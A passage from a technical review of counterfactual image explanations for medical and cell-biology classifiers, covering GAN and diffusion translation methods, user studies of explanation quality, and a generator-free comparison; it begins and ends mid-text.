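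Matsui and colleagues' training objective does not penalise large changes, although they describe the translations as minimal. They also replaced StarGAN's residual blocks with ordinary convolutional layers, which weakens the architecture's bias toward copying the input.

### Why a map received its label

Matsui and colleagues first asked why the classifier had labeled some maps as movement rather than emotion. They translated these maps to emotion and subtracted the originals. On average, the translated maps had more activity in the occipital cortex, which processes vision, and in lateral temporal and orbitofrontal areas. Subtracting the average movement map from the average emotion map highlighted only a small part of the occipital cortex.

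They consider the additional areas reasonable because earlier studies link these areas to emotions and faces. This suggests the generator learned something real about the emotion task. But its discriminator and class head learn from the labelled maps, so the generator could have learned this without f.

Matsui and colleagues then used the generator to explain f's mistakes. In one case, f had labelled an emotion map as social cognition. Translating the map to emotion added activity in the occipital cortex. They suspect that f had learned a bias in the dataset, since the emotion task used visual stimuli and the added activity probably reflects vision more than emotion. This would be a shortcut like the word "portable" on an X-ray. However, emotion maps have strong occipital activity on average, so the generator could add it even if f doesn't depend on it. A direct test would be to add only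 the occipital part of the residual to the misclassified map and run f on the result.

### Removing parts of the explanation

Matsui and colleagues tested the residuals as a whole. They set a share of the pixels in each residual to zero, starting with the lowest values, added the rest to the original map and ran f on the sum. The target was a randomly chosen wrong task for maps that f had classified correctly, and the correct task for maps it had misclassified. The table shows how many maps f assigned to the target.

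| Change added to the original map | Correctly classified maps (478) | Misclassified maps (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual | 476 (99.6%) | 40 (100%) |
| Residual without the lowest 20% of pixels | 470 (98.3%) | 40 (100%) |
| Without the lowest 40% | 327 (68.4%) | 39 (97.5%) |
| Without the lowest 60% | 125 (26.2%) | 38 (95.0%) |
| Without the lowest 80% | 9 (1.9%) | 24 (60.0%) |
| Difference of class averages | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (5.0%) |

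Misclassified maps needed much less of the residual, probably because an emotion map that f has mislabelled already has most of the features of an emotion map.

It is less clear which pixels matter. The paper describes removing the lowest values and doesn't mention ignoring their sign. If the sign counted, the test first removed the pixels where the generator had reduced activity the most, not those it had barely changed. The test also doesn't include a comparison with removing the same number of pixels at random.

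The last row of the table is a control. Matsui and colleagues added the difference between the two tasks' average maps to the original map in place of the residual. This control is much harder to beat than random noise because it contains real information about how the tasks differ, and it can be calculated from the labelled maps without a generator or f. If it had changed the predictions as often as the residuals did, there would have been little reason to train the generator. They multiplied the difference by factors from 0 to 5 and used the factor that changed the most predictions, so the control didn't fail merely because it was too weak.

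Even so, four successes out of 478 is oddly few. Adding several times the average difference between emotion and movement maps to a movement map should make it look more like an emotion map. Perhaps the result looked so unlike a real map that f assigned it to a third task. Running f on the average maps would show whether it classifies them correctly.

The residuals also differ from the control in two ways, because the generator adapts its changes to each map and learns from f. A StarGAN trained without the classifier loss would also adapt to each map, so comparing it with the full method would isolate the contribution of f.

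### A faint pattern that changes the prediction

Matsui and colleagues' third use of the generator was to amplify changes by repeated translation, as Narayanaswamy's team had done with retinal photographs. They translated a brain-activity map towards the same task eight times and subtracted the third result from the eighth, which left mainly what the later translations had added. In some cases this was a faint texture that looked nothing like brain activity.

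The researchers extracted 12 such patterns and added each one to all 518 validation maps. The maps looked almost the same as before, but the classifier f assigned them to the pattern's target task 55% of the time on average (with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points), compared with 14% for guessing.

This is the study's most direct evidence of what the classifier relies on, because the experiment changes only the pattern. But the pattern probably has no biological meaning. Matsui and colleagues link it to the weakness that makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

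The finding also casts doubt on the other explanations. If the generator adds a weaker version of the texture in a single translation, the texture may contribute to the nearly perfect flip rate while the viewer looks at the temporal lobe. It might also help explain why the residuals did so much better than the class averages, which would not contain a texture the generator invented. One could test this by blurring the residual before adding it back, which would remove the texture but keep the broad areas of activity. If f then returned to its original prediction, the broad areas would not be enough to explain the change.

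In *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals*, Marks (2026) explains two classifiers that predict emotional states from electrical recordings of the brain. The counterfactuals showed that both classifiers were sensitive to the edges of the time windows the recordings were cut into, which presumably have nothing to do with emotion. *CFBrainAug* (2026) explains an autism classifier that uses fMRI measurements of the connections between brain regions, and proposes the connections that change most in the counterfactual as candidate biomarkers. Like any residual, this ranking reflects the size of each change, not its effect on the diagnosis.

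### Making differences between cells visible

Untreated cells differ in appearance, and this natural variation can hide the effect of a drug or disease. As with the fly synapses, comparing each image with its translation removes most of this variation.

Bourou, Dubreuil and colleagues (2023), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation with Limited Data to Reveal Subtle Phenotypes*, compare two sets of images in this way, with no classifier to explain. (A phenotype is a cell's observable characteristics.) Microscopy experiments often produce few images, so the researchers modified CycleGAN to learn more from each one. The discriminators must also reconstruct degraded copies of real images, which encourages them to learn a fuller description of the cells.

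They first tried a drug with an obvious effect, using 200 images of untreated breast cancer cells and 200 of cells treated with a high dose of cytochalasin B. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones and is lower when the two sets are more alike. The FID was 77.84 with an ordinary CycleGAN and 55.36 with theirs. A drug with a known effect is useful for such a test, as are the programmed protein clumps in Funke Lab's artificial cells.

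The researchers then studied organoids, small brain-like tissues grown from stem cells, using 56 images of healthy organoids and 83 of organoids with a rare developmental disorder. The two groups looked the same by eye. Translating healthy images to diseased ones dimmed the blue marker and reduced the number of red cells, which the researchers interpret as fewer neural cells and less cell division. They say this needs further experiments. Weaker staining of the diseased organoids could also have dimmed the blue marker. Counting the nuclei and dividing cells in the 139 real images would be an easy first check on both findings.

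Lamiable, Champetier and colleagues did make such checks in *Revealing invisible cell phenotypes with conditional generative modeling* (2023). They also compare sets of images, and they say that they aren't explaining a classifier. Their GAN generates the same artificial cells in two conditions, because attempts to reproduce real images accurately enough had failed.

One of their datasets contained 200 blood slides on which microscopists had found no malaria parasites, although a genetic test was positive for half of them. Translating images from negative to positive made some blood cells paler and others spiky. It also removed staining debris, which is not a sign of infection. To check the first two changes, the team trained separate networks to recognise pale and spiky cells, ran them on the real images, and did find slight differences in both between the negative and positive images.

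A simple classifier distinguished the positive slides from the negative ones with 74% accuracy, possibly by using the debris. Lamiable and colleagues argue that researchers should look for such differences before training a classifier, so they can make it ignore the irrelevant ones.

Their measurements also show that generated images can make an effect look more consistent than it is. The drug nocodazole breaks up the Golgi apparatus, a structure that normally sits near the centre of the cell. The team measured the average size of the Golgi spots in treated and untreated cells, then divided the difference by the typical variation between images. The result was 0.40 for real images and 1.08 for generated ones. The difference in size was only about a fifth larger in the generated images, but they varied less than half as much as the real ones. Someone who had seen only generated cells would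 therefore expect treated cells to be far easier to recognise than they are.

A generator can also make effects too small. Menten, Holland and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning*, used a network adapted from StarGAN to change the apparent age and sex of people in retinal scans. They wanted to study how an individual's retina changes with age, not to explain a classifier. In two of the four retinal layers they measured, the effects were slightly smaller in the generated scans than in real ones.

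### Drug effects and plate effects

Laboratories grow and photograph cells on plates, and small differences in staining or lighting between plates can look like effects of a drug. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling*, a review of research on cell images, notes that models often learn these differences if doing so helps meet the training objective.

*Predicting cell morphological responses to perturbations using generative modeling* (Palma, Theis and Lotfollahi, 2025) demonstrates the problem with experiments on IMPA, a network built on StarGAN v2 that translates images of untreated cells into images of treated ones. The researchers used classifiers only to check the results. When they trained IMPA on uncorrected images, it reproduced technical differences and missed the strong effect of the drug BVT-948. They then used IMPA to make all the images look as if they came from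 a single plate and trained it again, and it captured the effect. This correction needs treatments to be spread over several plates, because if all the cells that received a drug were on one plate, removing the plate's effect could also remove the drug's effect.

Their comparison with other networks also shows that a classifier can label generated images correctly even when the images miss part of a drug's effect. The original StarGAN changed the brightness of the cells but tended to keep the shape of untreated ones. Yet a separately trained classifier assigned StarGAN's images to the correct type of drug slightly more often than IMPA's. The classifier may depend mainly on brightness, or StarGAN may have added patterns that people don't notice.

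*CellFlux* (2025) uses flow matching to compare untreated and treated cells. It starts from untreated cells in the same batch as the treated ones, so differences between batches affect both images and largely cancel out. By 2026, realism was no longer the main obstacle. On three standard datasets, the flow-matching models in *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) produce images that are about as close to unseen real images as other real images are. Like *CellFlux*, they model differences between sets of images and don't explain a classifier. Their realistic images can still contain plate effects, since real images do.

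Small datasets remain difficult for GANs. Bourou, Castaño Segade and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models*, again compare sets of images without explaining a classifier. With 100 training images, CycleGAN kept the original cells recognisable but didn't reproduce the target phenotype well. They had more success with a diffusion model pretrained on a huge collection of ordinary pictures. Measurements on real images confirmed the direction of the changes for the Golgi apparatus and neurons with a Parkinson's mutation.

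### Explaining classifiers of cells and tissue

In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) return to explaining a classifier. They train a diffusion model with a classifier loss and learn several directions in which an image's code can shift, each meant to produce a different visible change. They then run the classifier on the shifted images and keep only the directions that change its output most. In their tests, some directions altered the image but hardly affected the output, and this step removes them.

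In images of breast cancer cells treated with latrunculin B, one direction removed nearly all the cells, another removed most of the cytoplasm, and a third moved the nuclei closer together while dimming the red channel. The third direction combines two changes, and the classifier may respond to only one of them.

In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) explain classifiers of cancer tissue. They treat their counterfactual images as evidence about the classifier and use separate tests to judge whether the changes make biological sense. For a classifier that predicts microsatellite instability, a biomarker in colorectal cancer, they separate changes in staining from changes in tissue structure and find that structure accounts for most of the effect on the prediction.

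## What people learn from translated images

The tests so far either ran a classifier on altered images or measured features in real ones. An explanation also has to work for the person who looks at it, but few researchers have checked this. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of papers that tested counterfactual explanations of images on users, although researchers had developed many counterfactual methods specifically for images.

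Such tests can measure whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the classifier's answers, or whether it helps them find the classifier's mistakes. An explanation can do well on the first two measures and still fail on the third. If the classifier f relied only on the word "portable", a doctor might still find translated images of cloudy lungs convincing and predict f's answers well, because most films with the word also show cloudy lungs.

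### Predicting the classifier's answer

Mertes and colleagues tested GANterfactual, their CycleGAN with a classifier loss, on 118 people from an online platform. Only eight had experience in health care. Each person saw one type of explanation: translated images, LIME or LRP. LIME approximates the classifier with a simpler model and highlights the image patches that mattered most for the prediction. LRP starts from the classifier's output and passes relevance scores back through the network to the pixels.

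Participants saw 12 X-rays and had to predict whether f had classified each one as pneumonia. A slider faded the original into either the translated image or a version with a heatmap. After each answer, participants learned what f had predicted. The team randomly chose six X-rays that f had classified correctly and six that it had misclassified, with three pneumonia and three healthy images in each group. Someone who diagnosed every patient correctly and assumed that f did the same would therefore have predicted f's classification correctly for only six X-rays.

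The table shows by how much the group with translated images outscored the other two groups. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting f's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what f uses | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Confidence in one's predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
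| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |

An effect size of 1.5 is very large. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person shown translated images would have scored higher than about 93% of the people shown heatmaps.

The LIME group was much worse at predicting f's outputs than the group with translated images, but trusted the system about as much. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified.

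The prediction result has a serious weakness, because the direction of the change reveals the answer. A counterfactual image always moves away from the class that f predicted. If the lungs cloud over as the slider moves, f must have predicted "healthy", and if they clear, "pneumonia". Anyone who understands this rule can answer without knowing what f uses, and the feedback after each X-ray helps others discover it. The LIME and LRP heatmaps contain no such clue. As Mertes and colleagues explain, cloudy and clear areas occur in similar places, so the heatmaps mainly show where f distinguishes them.

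Balancing correct and wrong predictions doesn't remove the clue, since the rule works equally well for both. Mertes and colleagues don't mention leaving out translations that failed to change the prediction, but even those would normally change the lungs in a way that gives the same clue.

The task therefore shows that people without medical training could see whether a lung was becoming cloudier or clearer, but not that they could predict f's answer for a new X-ray without a translated image beside it. If f relied on the word "portable" and the generator added both the word and the clouding, someone who watched only the lungs could still get all 12 answers right. This group was more confident only when its predictions were correct, which Mertes and colleagues take as a sign that the confidence was justified. The rule could also explain this result, since people who had worked it out would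 be both confident and right.

The written descriptions don't have this weakness, because participants had to say what they thought the AI pays attention to. The team gave full marks to answers that mentioned opacity or something similar, because opacity defined the pneumonia class in the training data. Opacity is therefore a difference between the classes, but the study didn't separately test whether f relies on it. In the "portable" example, a participant who wrote "cloudy lungs" would have received full marks for a wrong answer.

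A better test would show participants some translated images and then ask them to predict f's answers for new X-rays shown without translations. Alternatively, each X-ray could come with two translations, one towards "healthy" and one towards "pneumonia", so that participants would see both clearing and clouding whatever f had predicted. The smaller of the two changes might still be a clue to f's answer, but a much less obvious one.

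### A comparison with no explanation

The X-ray study had no control group without explanations, so its results don't show whether the translated images helped people or the heatmaps confused them. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. In that study, 131 young adults predicted whether a classifier had labelled each of eight pictures of shoes as an ankle boot or a sneaker. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong. One group saw counterfactual images from a GAN, and another saw "alterfactual" images, which differ from the original as much as possible without changing the prediction. A third saw both, and a fourth saw only the original pictures.

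| Comparison | Difference in prediction accuracy (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual and no explanation | 0.28 | 0.258 |
| Alterfactual and no explanation | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| Both and no explanation | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Both and counterfactual | 0.69 | 0.006 |

Counterfactual images alone gave no significant advantage. This is surprising because participants could have inferred the classifier's prediction from them. The team used only counterfactuals that had changed the prediction, and the tutorial explained that they show a change to the other class, so a boot turning into a sneaker meant that the classifier had predicted "boot". Many participants apparently didn't reason this way, so the direction of the change may not explain the whole effect in the X-ray study. But the shoe pictures changed only a little, while Mertes and colleagues had designed the X-ray translations to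 be pronounced, which may have made this inference easier.

Alterfactual images may reveal the answer even more directly. The GAN's discriminator learns from the classes the classifier assigns and pushes each alterfactual image to look like the predicted class. If the classifier had mistaken a sneaker for a boot, the alterfactual image might look like a boot, and participants would only have to name it.

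The researchers also asked participants which features the classifier used, such as a boot shaft or the colour of the shoe. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered, and people without an explanation already did well, probably because people already know how boots differ from sneakers. Satisfaction was nearly the same in the three groups with explanations, at 3.54, 3.65 and 3.58 on a five-point scale, even though their prediction accuracy differed.

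### Ratings by doctors and engineers

Singla and colleagues also trained their generator with a classifier loss. They asked 12 radiology residents to assess six chest X-rays for an enlarged heart. The residents saw the classifier's decision before each explanation, so they didn't have to predict it. They then rated how much they agreed with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

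| Explanation | I understand the decision | The changes relate to an enlarged heart | It looks like a chest X-ray | It looks like the same patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | – | – | – |
| Saliency map | 3.31 | – | – | – |
| CycleGAN images | 3.24 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Images guided by the classifier | 3.72 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.14 |

Only the guided images significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation, but they did not score significantly higher than CycleGAN's. The residents found the guided changes more relevant to the diagnosis but CycleGAN's images more realistic. Many noticed no change in the CycleGAN images, and an image that barely changes will naturally look realistic and resemble the same patient.

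The two methods also differed in presentation. The guided images appeared as a video that changed gradually from a negative to a positive decision, while the CycleGAN video alternated between two images. The gradual change may have made the differences easier to follow, regardless of any effect of the classifier loss. The statistical test for understanding also treats the 72 ratings of each explanation as independent, although they came from only 12 people, so its p-value of 0.018 is a rough guide. The residents chose the guided images most often as the most helpful explanation, but it is unclear how often, because the figure is 57% of the answers in the paper's text and a mean of 0.24 in its table.

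The residents' comments show that people's ratings of their own understanding can mean little. In 23 of the 72 responses without an explanation, residents linked their understanding to the decision being correct, or assumed that the AI reasoned as they did. One resident assumed that the AI simply compared the width of the heart with that of the chest, although nothing in the study had suggested this.

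Other comments were more useful for checking the classifier. For both kinds of translated image, 17 responses mentioned changes in density, contrast or other properties unrelated to an enlarged heart. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to associate these properties with the diagnosis. The changes could equally be by-products of the generators.

In *Explaining Clinical Decision Support Systems in Medical Imaging using Cycle-Consistent Activation Maximization* (2020), Katzmann, Taubmann and colleagues also collected ratings, but of attribution maps. Activation maximisation means changing an image to raise one of a classifier's outputs as far as possible. One generator in their CycleGAN raises the score for a malignant lung lesion, and the other raises the score for a benign one. Both train on the same mixed set of CT images without class labels, so they learn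 about the classes only from the classifier, as in GANMEX. A penalty keeps each output close to the original image.

Every image goes through both generators, and the map is the difference between the two outputs:

$$R(x)=G^{+}(x)-G^{-}(x).$$

If both generators brighten the same spot by the same amount, the change cancels out, which removes some by-products that an ordinary residual would contain. On the test images, the classifier's average malignancy score was 0.47 for the originals, 0.82 after translation towards "malignant" and 0.29 after translation towards "benign".

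Eight medical engineers then rated maps of 24 lesions on a scale from −4 to 4, without knowing which method produced each map. The other methods were LRP, DeepSHAP and DeepTaylor, which also distribute the classifier's output over the pixels.

| Question | CycleGAN maps | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Does it look reasonable? | 1.92 | −1.52 |
| Does it make sense? | 1.76 | −1.54 |
| Does it look good? | 1.04 | −0.85 |

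The first two differences were significant, but the third was not. A single underlying preference accounted for about 85% of the variation in the answers, so the engineers may have been expressing much the same overall impression three times.

Katzmann and colleagues chose only lesions that the classifier had labelled correctly, to avoid confusing its errors with those of the maps. This makes sense for comparing image quality, but it leaves out the cases where a doctor most needs an explanation. Judging maps by plausibility can also favour the wrong one. If the classifier relied on a scanner artefact, a faithful map would mark the artefact and look implausible, while a misleading map that marked the lesion would look plausible.

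Other studies with experts measure realism. Ilanchezian and colleagues asked seven ophthalmologists and a group of AI experts to pick out the model-generated image from sets of three retinal images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a later account of this research, reports that the ophthalmologists could hardly tell generated images from real ones. Realism makes a counterfactual easier to interpret, but an expert can find an image realistic without learning anything about the classifier.

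### Finding out what is wrong with a classifier

To test whether people can find a classifier's flaws, researchers need to know what the classifier relies on. For this reason, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. The animals differ in leg position, but in the training images colour and the shape of the body's blocks were also related to the class. Because a program draws the pictures, the researchers could change one property at a time and run the classifier on the result. Changing the leg position altered 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and the background 2.6%. Changing the colour or block shape shifted predictions in a consistent direction, but changing the background did not.

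In the main study, 240 people judged which properties were relevant to the classifier. One group saw a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output. Another saw counterfactual images, and a third saw image regions that an automatic method had grouped into concepts. The counterfactual group did about as well overall as the grid group, although it identified some properties more accurately. The concept group did worse than the grid group.

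This result is discouraging for counterfactual images because the conditions were favourable. Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network, which can run the classifier's own calculation backwards from its internal features to a picture, so no separate generator could add class differences that the classifier ignores. A translation network can add such differences, so it might do worse than the grid. The grid is also limited, since it shows only which properties accompany a prediction. If every film with the word "portable" also had cloudy lungs, sorting the films by f's output would not show which of the two affected it.

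People may also fail to act on a flaw they have found. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants declared a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

Doctors can be too trusting as well. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about explanations that used text, images or both. Across all the methods, 50% of the physicians trusted false AI diagnoses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. In its separate count of effects on decisions, 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. More trust is an improvement only when the classifier is correct, so a study of translated images should record how often doctors follow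 the classifier when it is right and when it is wrong.

None of the studies of translation networks described here gave people a classifier with a known shortcut and asked them to find it. Such a study could use X-rays with a planted marker and compare translated images with heatmaps and a sorted grid. Participants would name the marker and then predict f's outputs for X-rays that have the marker or the disease but not both. In September 2026, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* still left for future work the question of whether clinicians find its counterfactual images useful for auditing models.

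### Learning about a disease

Translated images might also teach people about a disease, even when there is no classifier to explain. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 42 medical students and doctors with images from a different kind of generative model. Participants saw a real X-ray and two altered versions of it, and had to decide which version showed, for example, the same patient without pneumonia. They answered on a slider from 0 to 100 and scored 67 on average, where 100 would mean complete certainty in the right answer every time.

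Even people with medical training found it hard to recognise the intended condition in a generated X-ray, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The study's main test of diagnosis came before this exercise, so it can't show whether comparing the images made anyone better at reading real X-rays.

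## Comparison with diffusion models and with methods that use no generator

A generator has millions of weights, so it is about as hard to inspect as the classifier f. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that translation networks and similar methods explain one black box with another. If a generated scan changes the prediction, it is difficult to tell whether the visible changes reflect what f responds to, what the generator has learned about realistic scans, or an accident of the optimisation. The researchers developed a method without a generator and, in one of the few direct comparisons of this kind, tested it against GANterfactual and a diffusion method.

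### Building a counterfactual from other images

The method starts with images that f classifies as diseased. A program called ReX finds which of their pixels are enough for that prediction. It divides an image into four parts, blacks out every combination of them, and runs f on each result. It then subdivides the parts that mattered, and repeats the whole process from different starting divisions. Pixels rank highly if they often appear in combinations that preserve the prediction. ReX collects pixels from the top of the ranking until they are enough, on their own, for f to predict the disease. In a stricter version, which gave the best results, removing these pixels must also change the prediction.

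To explain why f classified a scan as healthy, the program finds the most similar diseased scan and lists the brightness values of its decisive pixels. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the centre of the area those pixels occupied. It then shifts the brightness of every pixel inside the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list and runs f. If the prediction stays the same, the program takes larger steps and then tries a larger rectangle. The search ends when f predicts the disease or the scan has changed by more than a set limit. An optional last step smooths the edges.

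Everything outside the edited area stays the same, so if f's prediction flips, f must respond to something inside that area. A translated image can't show this without further tests. But the list contains brightness values without their arrangement, so the method can make a patch as bright as a tumour without reproducing the tumour's texture. If f relies on texture, the search may fail, or it may find a change in brightness that flips the prediction for a different reason.

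### Flips within a distance limit

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on brain MRI slices from patients with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing tumour, and on photographs of skin lesions. For each dataset, they used an existing classifier and explained all of its negative classifications, both correct and incorrect, which covered 560 brain images and 277 skin images.

A counterfactual counted as a success only if the prediction changed and the distance from the original stayed below a limit. The limits ranged up to the 99th percentile of the distances between different images in the same dataset. Distance was measured in four ways. L1 and L2 are based on differences between individual pixels. SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares a trained network's responses to the two images, which agrees better with human judgements of similarity.

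The stricter version of the generator-free method succeeded on 85% of the brain images at a distance limit of 0.25 for LPIPS or 0.2 for SSIM, and on 67% of the skin images at 0.48 for LPIPS or 0.21 for SSIM. GANterfactual changed the prediction for most of the brain images, but none of its images came within even the largest L1 or L2 limit. The diffusion method's brain images also changed the prediction but were much further from the originals than those of the generator-free method. On the skin images, both generators did better than the generator-free method once the limit was loose enough, because they altered the images far more.

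Kelly and colleagues also measured the distances between all pairs of images before and after each method altered them. GANterfactual's outputs were much more alike than the originals, and the distances between them formed a sharp peak. The researchers conclude that the network had learned to turn every image into nearly the same counterfactual, which is a form of mode collapse. The network must have weakened or erased some of the differences between the original scans, because adding the same tumour to every scan would have left their L1 and L2 distances unchanged. An identical addition cancels out when one scan is subtracted from another. The diffusion method also made the skin images more alike, but it made the brain images less alike.

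These results may reflect one training run more than translation networks in general. By L1 and L2 distance, every counterfactual brain image from GANterfactual was at least as far from its original as 99% of pairs of different scans are from each other. The counterfactual X-rays of Mertes and colleagues, who developed GANterfactual, kept the structure of the lungs, so training probably failed here, or the images had a different brightness scale. Kelly and colleagues trained both generators with default settings. Mertes and colleagues had about 10,000 training X-rays, each from a different patient, while the brain dataset has 3,929 slices from 110 patients and the skin dataset has 1,250 images. Tuning might have prevented the collapse, although a hospital with a small dataset and no specialist could easily get the same result.

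The measure also suits the generator-free method, which increases the change in small steps and stops as soon as the classifier's prediction flips, whereas Mertes and colleagues designed GANterfactual to make pronounced changes. A more serious problem is that adversarial examples would probably score better on this test than all the methods. Success within a distance limit therefore doesn't show that a counterfactual is a good explanation unless people can also interpret the change.

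Kelly and colleagues accept that their edits may look unrealistic, arguing that an audit should reveal what f classifies as disease, even if it is a patch that resembles no tumour. This is a good argument when the goal is to find flaws, but it is less useful for understanding how f recognises real tumours, because f may respond to an artificial patch for reasons that rarely matter in real scans.

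### Diffusion models guided by the classifier

A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. For a counterfactual, the retinal study *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* adds only half of the noise steps to a patient's photograph, so that much of its layout survives, and then removes the noise again. During this process, the gradient of the classifier pushes the image towards the target class k, and a distance penalty pulls it back towards the original x₀. In simplified form, each step aims for

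$$\tilde{\mu}_t=\mu_t+\Sigma_t\bigl[a\,\nabla\log f_k(\hat{x})-\lambda_d\,\nabla d(\hat{x},x_0)\bigr].$$

μ_t is the slightly cleaner image that the diffusion model would predict by itself, Σ_t is the variance of that step, and x̂ is the current estimate of the finished image. The weights a and λ_d set the strength of the push and the pull.

The diffusion model trains without class labels or f, so the same model can help explain many classifiers. It also has no discriminator that rewards every difference between the classes. But like GANMEX's discriminator, it learns which features usually occur together, so it may still add a feature that f does not use.

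When Ilanchezian and colleagues used an ordinary classifier's gradient to add diabetic retinopathy to images of healthy eyes, the lesions were hardly noticeable. A robust classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, produced clear lesions, but its balanced accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary one. They therefore adjusted the robust classifier's gradient until it lay within a certain angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient. This makes the changes easier to see, but some of them may come from the robust classifier, so a user would still have to test whether the ordinary classifier responds to a particular lesion.

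The flip rate depends on the strength of the distance penalty.

| Distance penalty λ_d | Flip rate, diseased to healthy | Flip rate, healthy to diseased |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 73.0% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 98.6% |
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 100% |

With a penalty of 0.2, the model removed lesions more completely but also redrew the blood vessels, so the result looked less like the same eye. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose 0.5 and describe the choice as partly a matter of judgement.

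When experts tried to pick the generated photograph out of three, they were right 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The study also included a method without a generator, which follows the gradients of a robust classifier directly. Ophthalmologists spotted its images 90% of the time, partly because it left wavy patterns around lesions. In a separate test, five ophthalmologists graded 81% of real photographs and 78% of generated ones correctly, which suggests that the added and removed lesions made medical sense. However, the researchers had chosen generated photographs that most participants in the first test had taken for real.

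The diffusion model did less well on cross-sectional OCT scans. Ophthalmologists recognised 67% of the scans that it changed from diseased to healthy. It filled cavities with normal-looking tissue but didn't restore the retina's normal thickness. CycleGAN also tends to change texture more readily than shape. In the diffusion model's case, the classifier may be partly responsible, since Ilanchezian and colleagues suspect that it learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness.

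The comparison included no GAN because the earlier StyleGAN study of the retina didn't provide enough code or detail to reproduce its method.

### Diffusion models in pathology

The pathology method of Žigutytė and colleagues, MoPaDi, is the diffusion method in Kelly and colleagues' comparison. It compresses a small piece of a tissue image into a code z of 512 numbers, from which a diffusion model can rebuild the image. A classifier trained on these codes gives each class c a score s_c. To create a counterfactual, the program shifts the code in the direction that raises the target class's score,

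$$\hat{z}=z+\alpha\cdot 512\cdot\nabla_z s_c(z),$$

and the diffusion model turns the new code into an image. A larger α gives a stronger change. At the higher settings, 97% to 100% of the images changed class in tests on liver, lung and breast cancer. Specialists mistook 41.7% of the generated images for real ones. For a colorectal cancer biomarker, three classifiers built on other feature extractors also shifted towards the intended class, so a pattern tailored to one classifier is unlikely to explain the change.

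Copying regions back can't isolate the effect of staining, because staining affects the whole image. To test staining, they made two hybrids from each pair, one with the original's structure and the counterfactual's staining, and the other with the reverse. Changing images towards the positive class for the biomarker raised the classifier's score by a median of 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from staining. The division is approximate because the program that transfers the staining may also alter the structure. The same test would work on image pairs from a CycleGAN.

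MoPaDi explains a classifier that works on MoPaDi's own codes, so a hospital would have to adapt the method to explain a classifier already in use. Without this adaptation, MoPaDi would be at a disadvantage in Kelly and colleagues' comparison, because the classifier guiding the images would differ from the one used to evaluate them. Žigutytė and colleagues describe GANs as outdated, less stable to train and lower in image quality, but they don't test a GAN on the same tissue.

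*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, November 2026) extended diffusion counterfactuals from small pieces to whole tissue slides. The program chooses a visual concept typical of the target class, such as irregular glands, and adds it to the areas the classifier weights most. In one test on whole slides, the average predicted probability of a tumour rose from about 0.02 to 0.72 after about 50 pieces were edited, and to 0.99 after about 140. Six pathologists blindly reviewed 30 cases, two per case. In 58 of the 60 assessments, they found the edited image more typical of the target class than the original. In 55, they found it more plausible than the images from two simplified versions of the same method, neither of which was a GAN.

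The edits can go further than the classifier requires. In one kidney image, the predicted probability of a tumour reached 0.999 at 40% of the full editing strength, so the remaining 60% only exaggerated the tumour. *CPathOGen* (2026) adds a check on the generator. It uses an image to test a classifier only after recovering the requested change from that image.

### Changing or measuring separate properties

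StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style*, tries to change one visible property at a time. It trains an encoder and a StyleGAN generator to rebuild each image, with a loss that penalises differences between f's scores for the original and rebuilt images. This discourages the generator from losing details that f uses. StylEx then changes each style value separately, measures the average effect on f, and keeps the values with the largest effects. In 2024, Lang and colleagues made StylEx part of a four-step workflow: train a classifier, train the generator, find and display the properties, and have a panel of experts from several fields suggest reasons for them. Across eight tasks, they found known signs of disease as well as confounders, such as underexposed X-rays that the classifier tended to call abnormal, and eye makeup that it associated with low haemoglobin. They present the results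 as hypotheses because the workflow isn't designed to establish causes. A single style value may also change two properties at once.

The latent-space attacks of Goldwasser and Hooker can change several properties at once and then measure each one. They encode an image as a short list of numbers z, and repeatedly adjust the list in the direction that raises the output of f for the generated image G(z):

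$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z)).$$

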